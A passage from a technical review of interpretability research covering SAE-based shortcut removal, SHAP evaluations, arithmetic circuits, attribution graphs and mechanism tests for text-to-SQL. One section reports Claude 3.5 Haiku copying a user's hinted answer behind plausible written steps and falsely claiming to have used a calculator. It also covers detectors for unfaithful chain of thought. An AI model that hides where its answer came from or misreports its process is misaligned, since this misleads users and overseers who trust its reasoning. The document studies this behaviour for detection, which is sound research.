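Marks and colleagues retrained the probe on the original biased biographies, with the 55 features still deleted. Gender still predicted every training label, so a probe that could easily read gender from the remaining activations would probably have gone back to using it. However, the retrained probe's match with gender stayed at 52%. This is good evidence that the deleted features contained most of the gender information the probe could use.

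Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a shortcut without knowing in advance what it is. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because they had chosen the data to make gender the shortcut and then judged the features themselves. Somebody without that knowledge would probably still have noticed the shortcut, since many of the features detected gendered names and pronouns. A shortcut with no familiar name, such as the writing habits of one website, would be a harder test.

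SHIFT can delete the features without balanced data, but Marks and colleagues needed such data to show that the deletion had worked. An auditor with only the biased biographies would get a plausible list of features but couldn't check it. The list also covers only what the SAEs capture. Their reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT leaves those errors in place, including any shortcut information they contain.

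*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends checking three things about an SAE feature: whether deleting it removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. The biography experiment provides evidence on the first point for 55 features as a group, but it doesn't show what any one of them does alone.

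### From shortcut removal to an SAE benchmark

Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automated test of SAEs, so they had to replace the person who judges the features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and found that scores with and without its judgments correlated at 0.81. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then included a version without a judge in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs.

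This version, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a probe trained on biased data. It uses labels for the spurious attribute, such as gender, to find the SAE features most associated with it, sets a fixed number of them to zero, and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced data without retraining. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still uses the test, describes a score of 1 as recovering all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation and 0 as recovering none. In symbols, this is

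$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after deletion}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

On this scale, SHIFT's result without retraining would be $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9) = 0.86$.

The benchmark therefore measures whether an SAE puts a known shortcut into a few features that can be deleted. It does not test whether a person could recognise a shortcut nobody had named, which is the most attractive part of SHIFT for an auditor.

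SCR also has problems as a measure of SAE quality. Chanin (2026), who had worked on SAEBench, audited its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and built a perfect SAE from those features. With 10 deletions, a standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse: the rank correlation between the score and one measure of true quality was −0.64.

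A likely reason is that the spurious attribute in this artificial test is a single true feature. A perfect SAE needs only one deletion to remove it, so the other 9 or 499 deletions can only remove other information, possibly including the relevant information. Whatever the cause, the score is unreliable for ranking SAEs. With 10 deletions, it fell during training for two of four SAEs trained on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin recommends avoiding the test altogether. His audit doesn't undermine the biography result, which depends on one classifier's accuracy before and after a deletion.

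### Doubts about SAEs in practical use

Karvonen and colleagues had already acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark tasks. Chanin summarises three other negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data had shifted. Wu and colleagues found that prompting, or adding the average difference between two groups' activations, controlled a model's behaviour better than SAE features did. A team at Google DeepMind reported similar problems on a safety-related task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

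These comparisons matter less for finding an unknown shortcut, because logistic regression needs labels for what it detects, while an SAE provides a list of candidates that nobody had to specify. But the result on shifted data is a reason for caution, since a shortcut-free classifier has to stay accurate when the data shifts.

Stability is a more direct problem for SHIFT. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better design choices can make features more consistent, and report a consistency score of 0.80 for one type of SAE. This score and the 30% figure measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. If the features vary, an auditor who retrained the SAEs might have to judge a different list of features.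 The classifier's final accuracy could still be the same, because different sets of features can contain the same gender information. Repeating SHIFT with several SAEs would show whether the accuracy stays the same.

Chanin also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including some that edit a model's behaviour. The biography experiment has no such control. Deleting 55 of the 67 features at random would show how much of the improvement came from the person's choices, but Marks and colleagues didn't report doing this.

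### Larger models and simpler baselines

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the biography test with two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso. Each cell gives occupation accuracy and then accuracy for the worst group:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
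|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |

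Without retraining, SHIFT's advantage disappears on the larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed the shortcut, lowering the gender score from 79.5% to 51.6% (50% means no reliance on gender), but occupation accuracy rose by only about 3 points. A classifier that guessed at random would also score 50% for gender, so a gender score near 50% alone doesn't show that a classifier has started to use the relevant information.

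Retraining the probe raised occupation accuracy to 94.2%, so the activations still contained information about occupation after the deletion. The old probe's weights no longer suited those activations. But the retrained probe is a different classifier. Its accuracy shows how well a probe can predict occupation without the deleted features, and is much weaker evidence about how the original classifier used the remaining features, including whether it relied on occupation.

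The concept bottleneck does almost as well as retrained SHIFT on the largest model, 94.7% against 96.0%, and doesn't need an SAE. However, someone has to list keywords for the intended task, and the method doesn't diagnose what went wrong. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of SAE features, is another strong and simple alternative.

CircuitLasso finds candidate features by fitting a linear regression from the SAE features to the label, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person then identifies the gender-related features among those that remain. On Gemma-2-9B, finding the candidates took 107 seconds of computation, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times don't include reading the features, of which there were 59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT. At a minute per feature, reading would take about an hour with either method, so saving 13 minutes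 of computation helps, but reading would still take most of the time.

SHIFT estimates each feature's effect on the classifier under examination, while CircuitLasso ranks features by their weights in a new regression model that predicts the label. If two features always occur together in the biased data, the regression's penalty may drop one of them, even if the original classifier uses both.

### SHAP values for SAE features

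Xie and Al-Moubayed also explained a newly trained probe, but tested the explanation on the underlying language model. They asked whether SHAP values for SAE features predict the effects of changing those features. They used GPT-2 Small to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2, with an SAE that had 32,768 features for the residual stream at layer 7.

They trained two probes to predict sentiment from the SAE features at a sentence's last token. A linear probe on all the features reached 76.1% accuracy. A small neural network reached 73.5% using only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

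Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated SHAP values for each probe's output and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. To test the averages, they increased each of the 116 features in turn at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They then calculated two rank correlations. The one for importance ignores signs and compares the size of a feature's score with the size of its effect. The one for direction keeps the signs. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

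| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Probe weights, linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient × input, neural probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The largest SHAP correlation, 0.279, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random groups of 20 features, no individual result remained significant after correction.

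The attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. For the neural probe, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. For the linear probe, all three reduce to the same formula, so they agree perfectly. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that any of them is faithful. This is right, and it applies to any audit that relies on such agreement. The three methods use the same probe and reference sentences, so they can share errors.

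### Why the average direction was uninformative

The missing correlation with direction looks like a serious failure, but the way the researchers averaged the SHAP values could produce it even if every individual value were correct. For the linear probe, feature $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and its SHAP value in a sentence is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's activation in that sentence and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 reference sentences. Averaging over the 2,000 test sentences gives

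$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j).$$

Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so $\bar{x}_j$ and $\mu_j$ should be nearly equal. For example, if a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activation of 0.30 in the test sentences, then $\Phi_j = +0.04$ when its average in the reference sentences is 0.28, and $\Phi_j = -0.04$ when that average is 0.32. The sign depends on which 100 sentences the researchers drew, even though the probe's weight is positive in both cases.

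The neural probe has the same problem. Swapping a sentence with a reference sentence reverses the sign of every exact Shapley value, so when both sets of sentences are sampled from the same data, the values should average out to about zero regardless of what the model does. Averaging only over sentences in which a feature is active would largely avoid this.

The linear probe's weights, which don't involve this averaging, had the strongest correlation with direction (0.410) in the test of all 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the SHAP values of individual sentences by deleting features active in those sentences. These values had correlations with direction of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one, while the averaged values had correlations of −0.311 and −0.438 on the same features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction,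 which fits the formula. But most of the gap comes from the averaged values' negative correlations, since the correlations for individual sentences are only slightly above zero.

Among active features, averaged SHAP values tracked importance better than individual ones for the neural probe, with a correlation of 0.371 against 0.077. Individual values had seemed far better when the researchers included inactive features. Deleting an inactive feature changes nothing, and the SHAP values for a particular sentence partly reflect which features are active in it.

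### The probe and the language model

Another complication with the importance correlations is that SHAP explains the probe, while the experiment measures a change in GPT-2's own output. The probe reads GPT-2's activations without affecting them, so a feature could be important for one but not the other. The four layers after layer 7 might not use a feature that the probe uses heavily. Or GPT-2 might use two features that carry the same information, while the linear probe's penalty keeps only one.

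In the linear probe, for example, setting one feature to zero changes the output by exactly $w_j x_j$, and the SHAP formula correctly describes how each feature moves the output from its average. If SHAP values for a single sentence fail to predict GPT-2's behaviour, they are still correct for the probe, but the probe is an imperfect guide to GPT-2, or the choice between "wonderful" and "awful" is an imperfect measure of sentiment.

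Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the explanations apply to the language model. That is a reasonable question, since researchers often use probes to make claims about the underlying model. But a weak correlation can't show how much of the failure is due to SHAP. Measuring the effects of the same changes on both the probe and GPT-2 would help. If SHAP predicted the probe's response but not GPT-2's, the problem would be the difference between the two. Marks and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because the probe was the classifier they wanted to explain, and they measured the effects of the deletions on it.

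### Inserted and deleted sentiment

To get cases with a known answer, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits, deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence and adding "it was" followed by a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the measure works but misses the direction of a fair number of obvious changes.

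They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activations had changed than to randomly chosen ones. It did so for inserted sentiment, with an AUC of 0.792, but did little better than guessing on deletions, with an AUC of 0.520. The SHAP values also predicted the effects of removing individual features better after insertions (a correlation of 0.536) than after deletions (0.254). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes many changes across the features, each too small to detect.

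The two edits also differ in position, which could explain much of the gap. The researchers read the features at the last token of each sentence, and the inserted word was always right beside it. A deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence, so its effect on the last token may have been weaker. Deleting the clause they had just added would keep the position the same and show whether SHAP works less well for deleted words than for added ones.

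## Arithmetic and answers copied from a hint

The task-relevant information in a sum such as 36 + 59 is the two numbers and the plus sign, which determine the answer, but it's less clear which computation a benchmark should test. A model could add the digits from right to left and carry the 1, as taught in school, recall the answer from its training data, or combine several rough rules about numbers. SHAP could credit the 36 and the 59 in all three cases, so researchers have examined the computation inside the model.

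### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models that are now old: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their main results are for Llama 3 8B. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

They found the circuit by activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They judged a component important if the swap made the original answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer.

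To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations. Let $r$ be the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit's score is

$$F = \frac{r_{\text{circuit}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{none}}},$$

where $r_{\text{none}}$ is the value when averages replace every component. The score was 0.96 on average across the four operations, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as 96% of the model's performance. This isn't the same as getting 96% of the answers right. The ratio $r$ reaches 1 only when the correct answer has the highest logit, so a circuit that scored 0.96 on every prompt would get every prompt wrong.

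In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score. Many responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to the size of one operand or to its remainder, such as whether the first number was even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns.

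Each rule also supports many wrong answers, but the rules overlap on the right one. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports those from 140 to 160, and a third supports those ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two ablations. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. They then chose neurons separately for each prompt. Switching off neurons whose rules fit the prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose rules didn't. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer left accuracy near zero.

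The ablations show that the model needs these neurons, but the sorting procedure partly guarantees the pattern. For neurons that promote particular results, the procedure used their contribution to the correct answer's logit on each prompt, so removing them on the prompts where they contributed most was likely to do the most damage. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that the types of rule reflect patterns that people could recognise.

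### How an attribution graph is built

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to read. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a method that uses more interpretable units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph, a map of the steps by which a model arrives at one output token:

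1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive on any given input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to get from a layer's input to its output.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features. Add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
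3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$. The contributions to a feature add up to the input that determines its activation.
4. Remove the less important nodes and connections. This usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
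5. Name the remaining features, as researchers do with a sparse autoencoder, and group similar ones.

Unlike a SHAP explanation of the input, the graph includes features inside the model, so a stored fact can have its own node.

The error nodes make the rebuilt model's output match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match isn't evidence that both models use the same mechanism. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph can show what information moved between positions but not why.

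### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and estimated that the sum was near 92. The other added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and determined that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

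The "6 plus 9" feature resembles an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Writing $f(a,b)$ for the total relative to that threshold,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

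Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the activation of the features for the final 6. The last-digit route collapsed while the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The two routes would give this answer if the model added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits, but the interventions do support the separation between the two routes.

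When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer showed the same two routes as before. The explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce that answer.

### Is the mixture a shortcut?

There is a good case that the model's method of addition isn't a shortcut. The model uses both numbers and the operation, and its answer changes when they change. Parts of the method also work outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active when Haiku predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

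Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models. They identified the important neurons separately for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, and a small set appeared in all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

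Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. This is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, because the copied activations came from layers where a probe can already decode the answer, so the swap may have transferred an answer the model had already computed. The swap does show that the formats use compatible neurons to produce the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the heuristics are a trick for one kind of prompt.

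The mixture is arguably a shortcut because addition has a general method that these rules don't follow. Llama3-8B makes mistakes even on numbers below 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the failed prompts matched more heuristic neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

Haiku's two routes would also be difficult to extend to long numbers. When the last digit is known, the size estimate must be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right number. That is an accuracy of 5% for a sum near 100, but one part in 200,000 for a sum near a million, so the model would need more routes for the middle digits. The schoolbook method handles numbers of any length by repeating the same step and passing on the carry.

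Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for that carry in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could decode the carry from the activations. To test whether the model used it, Dalton chose pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, then tried to swap the carry inside the model. Directly patching the activations produced the predicted answer in none of the 64 pairs. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 12.5% of pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version. The model may still have a carrying procedure, because the experiment may have targeted the wrong place or assumed too simple a form for the carry.

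A model may also switch methods as numbers get longer, though the evidence is indirect. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that Gemini Pro's errors on plain addition didn't fit a formula that assumes the same procedure for numbers of every length. The errors did fit when the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure.

The right answer depends on what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. The mixture is a legitimate way to add short numbers, but it is a shortcut if they wanted evidence that a model can carry out a general procedure, because a model that scores well on short sums this way wouldn't do as well on long ones. Testing longer sums would reveal this limit without access to the model's internals.

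### Working back from a suggested answer

Copying an answer from the prompt is a much clearer shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which the model can't work out directly. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps (chain-of-thought reasoning) and gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

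The attribution graph shows that Haiku worked backwards from the hint, dividing the suggested answer of 4 by 5 to get the intermediate value 0.8. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 would seem plausible to a reader who didn't check it.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the original model, its response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps consistently ended at the new suggestion. For comparison, they gave it a problem it can solve, involving the square root of 0.64. It always reached the correct answer, whatever the hint, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64.

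Changing the hint, a behavioural test, would have exposed the copying without a graph. The graph also shows that the hint affected an intermediate step, not just the final line. It doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because that probably depends on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

Without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed some calculation.

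The steps a model writes can still affect its answer. In Dalton's experiments, Olmo models from three stages of training all answered more accurately when given steps written by the fully trained model than when given steps from the earlier versions. Dalton also found that blocking the fully trained model's attention to statements about carries in its own reasoning changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to randomly chosen statements. A chain of thought can therefore contribute to the answer in one case and hide where the answer came from in another, even if the reasoning reads equally well in both.

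Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are selected successes. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that rate would give about 250 useful graphs. They report that a successful graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours, so reading all 250 would take 250 to 500 hours, not counting follow-up experiments. The useful graphs might also come from unusually simple questions, so the share of copied answers among them wouldn't be a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark. A graph with no sign of copying is only weak evidence that the model didn't copy, because the method often misses important parts of the computation.

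### Recalled or worked out

Haiku's developers also used the graphs to check whether the model had memorised an answer or worked it out. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answered "Austin". A model could recall this from a similar sentence in its training data, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital.

The graph showed both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the intermediate step could override the direct route. This is good evidence that Haiku used the two-step route, but not that it needed to, since the direct route alone might also have produced "Austin".

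This test used one hand-picked sentence, but an auditor could apply it to benchmark questions too. The auditor would identify a step needed to solve a question, replace it inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have recalled it, but the auditor might also have changed the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues caution against overstating how ready their method is for safety audits.

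### Automatic detection of unfaithful reasoning

Tracing every token in a long chain of thought is expensive, and a person still has to interpret the result. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automate the comparison between written reasoning and internal computation. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, has four steps:

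1. Choose a few tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. It favours tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows.
2. Trace a small attribution graph for those tokens, and use a neural network to turn each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. These lists represent the internal computation.
3. Represent the written reasoning by averaging the model's activations over each sentence at one middle layer.
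4. Link the sentences within each representation by order and similarity, then measure the distance between the two resulting structures. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The detector learns from examples that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. If $s$ is the distance for one example and $m$ is a chosen margin, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the label is faithful,} \\ \max(0,\, m - s) & \text{if the label is unfaithful.} \end{cases}$$

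Shen and colleagues tested it on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four subjects. They compared it with a language model that judged the written text against a rubric, and with CRV, an earlier detector that traces full circuits. Each cell gives accuracy and then F1, which is high only if a detector finds most unfaithful examples without raising many false alarms:

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge | CRV |
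|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-QA (logic) | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | out of memory |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | out of memory |

These figures come from the paper's main comparison. Its table of ablations swaps the AQuA and HLE-Bio results, apparently by mistake.

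CIE-Scorer had the best accuracy and F1 on all four datasets, but it misclassified 22% to 31% of the examples, and its F1 was only slightly higher than the language-model judge's on three of the datasets. Its gain in efficiency is clearer, since it traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half as much memory.

The scores measure agreement with labels from people who judged the reasoning by observable signs of unfaithfulness, without a record of what the model had computed. A detector could therefore do well by learning which texts look unfaithful to people. Shen and colleagues take the smaller distances they report for faithful examples as support for their idea. But the training loss directly rewards small distances for those examples, so the pattern doesn't show that the distance measures a gap between the text and the computation. The "written" side of the comparison also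 consists of the model's own activations.

The detector transferred well between some subjects, but poorly to and from AQuA, the dataset closest to the arithmetic examples. Most of the F1 scores in the AQuA transfers were less than half the detector's score when trained and tested on the same dataset. For AQuA, half of that same-dataset score is about 36, close to the random baseline of 37.4.

Planting hints would be a better test. Researchers could add different suggested answers to the same question and label the reasoning unfaithful when the answer follows the hint but the written steps don't mention the hint. The labels would then come from the model's behaviour, as they did for Haiku's cosine problem, rather than from how convincing its reasoning looked.

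## Text-to-SQL: a pass or fail test of the mechanism

An attribution graph needs a person to interpret it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose a more automatic method in a position paper. They specify rules that the right mechanism should obey, test them by changing the model's activations, and record a pass or fail. They argue that these scores can show exactly where a model generalises and where it exploits patterns.

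They try this on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns an English request into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The relevant information is unusually clear in this task because a query has to use the names in the schema, which defines a table and its columns (also called fields). If someone asks for customers' dates of birth, the column could be called `birthday`, `dob` or `birth_date`, and only the schema shows which.

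Habibi and colleagues trained two models of the same design, each with 33 million parameters. One was given the schema with every request. The other was never given it, so it had to learn which column names usually go with which words. On new requests, the model without the schema got 93.5% of the field names right. The researchers conclude that a memorising model can look competent when judged by accuracy, and that their test detects a failure that accuracy can't show.

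### Guessing the names without the schema

The 93.5% is less surprising given how the dataset was made. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) generated the requests in *TinySQL* from templates, with 200 possible table names and 300 possible column names. In the harder versions, they replaced 80% of the table names and 50% of the column names in the requests with synonyms, so a model can copy the other half of the column names from the request.

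The model can memorize synonyms for the column names, such as "date of birth" for `birthday` and "url" for `website`. TinySQL's training sets have 76,500 examples each, and a query selects about four columns on average, so each of the 300 column names comes up roughly 1,000 times. The test requests are new but use the same names. Relying on memorized synonyms is a shortcut because it would fail on a database with unfamiliar column names.

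Other ordinary measures do separate the two models. On exact match, the share of queries that are entirely correct, the model trained without the schema scored 72.1% and the one trained with it scored 94.0%. Field accuracy hides this gap because it scores each name separately. If errors were independent, a model with 93.5% field accuracy would get every name right in a query with five field names $0.935^5 = 71\%$ of the time, so a small error rate per name is enough to explain the lower score.

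Withholding the schema also separates them, because the model trained with it then dropped to 0%. This shows that the model needs the schema, at least in the prompt format it learned, but not that it reads the column names there. By changing names in either the request or the schema, Harrasse and colleagues found that a small model trained on TinySQL's simplest version took the table name from the schema but the field names from the request. This shortcut works whenever the field names in the request match the column names in the schema, so they added the synonym versions to prevent it. Without the schema, such a model could get every query wrong because it has no table name, even though it never used the schema's columns.

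### The three rules

The rules use pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. The model's output should be sensitive to that word. Copying activations from the run with the original word ("clean") into the run with the changed word ("corrupted") should restore the original output. The layer where this works should be the same across examples.

The first two can be written in terms of a logit difference $m$, here the logit of the original column name minus the logit of its replacement:

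$$\text{sensitivity} = m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{recovery}_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{patched at layer } \ell} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For the third, let $\ell_i^*$ be the layer with the highest recovery on example $i$. Consistency across $n$ examples is then the share that have the most common best layer:

$$\text{consistency} = \max_\ell \frac{\text{number of examples with } \ell_i^* = \ell}{n}.$$

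Each rule needs a threshold. Suppose that a model passes with a sensitivity of at least 1 and a recovery of at least 80%. Someone asks for customers' dates of birth, and the schema has a column called `birthday`. In the other prompt, `address` takes its place. These invented figures compare a model that follows the schema with one that mostly relies on its dictionary:

| | Follows the schema | Mostly guesses |
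|---|---|---|
| $m$, schema has `birthday` | 6 | 6 |
| $m$, schema has `address` instead | −4 | 4 |
| **Sensitivity** | **10** | **2** |
| $m$ after patching at layer 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| **Recovery** | **90%** | **90%** |

If layer 1 is also the best layer on their other examples, both models pass. But the second one still chooses `birthday` after that column is removed from the table, so its query would fail. Recovery is a ratio, so it is the same whether the schema word moved the output by 10 points or by 2. A stricter sensitivity rule could require the model to stop choosing a name that is no longer in the schema.

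### How much a pass shows

As expected, the model trained with the schema passed more often, on 76% of prompts. But the model trained without it, which was supposed to fail, still passed on 59%.

Suppose an answer is equally likely to have come from either model. After a pass, the probability that it came from the model trained with the schema is $0.76/(0.76+0.59) = 56\%$, up from 50%. After a fail, it is $0.24/(0.24+0.41) = 37\%$. Neither result is strong evidence of which model produced a single answer, so the test can't show exactly where a model generalises.

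Averages over many prompts are more useful. If the prompts are independent, about 60 per model are enough to make a 17-point gap twice its standard error. But an auditor usually has only one model, with no matching model trained without the schema to compare it to. A pass rate of 70% would be hard to interpret on its own, because it lies between the rates of a model that learned to use the schema and one trained without it.

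The size of the difference is also unclear, because the paper reports an overall effect of +1.23 in its text but +0.93 in its results table.

### Why patching the changed word works so easily

The recovery rule may be easy to pass because the two prompts in each pair differ by only one word. Before layer 0, their residual streams differ only at that word's position, so restoring the whole stream there is the same as putting the original word back in the prompt. Recovery is then exactly 100% in any model whose output depends on the word, however the model uses it.

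When the patch is applied after layer 0, other positions have had one layer in which to take in information from the wrong word. The remaining layers can still use the restored word, so recovery will often stay high when the patch is applied a few layers later. High recovery at these early layers mostly shows that the model hasn't finished moving information from the word's position to other positions.

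This argument is based on the experiment's design, and its strength depends on what the experimenter patches. Replacing only the output of one attention head or MLP layer leaves the wrong word's own representation in the residual stream, so high recovery isn't guaranteed.

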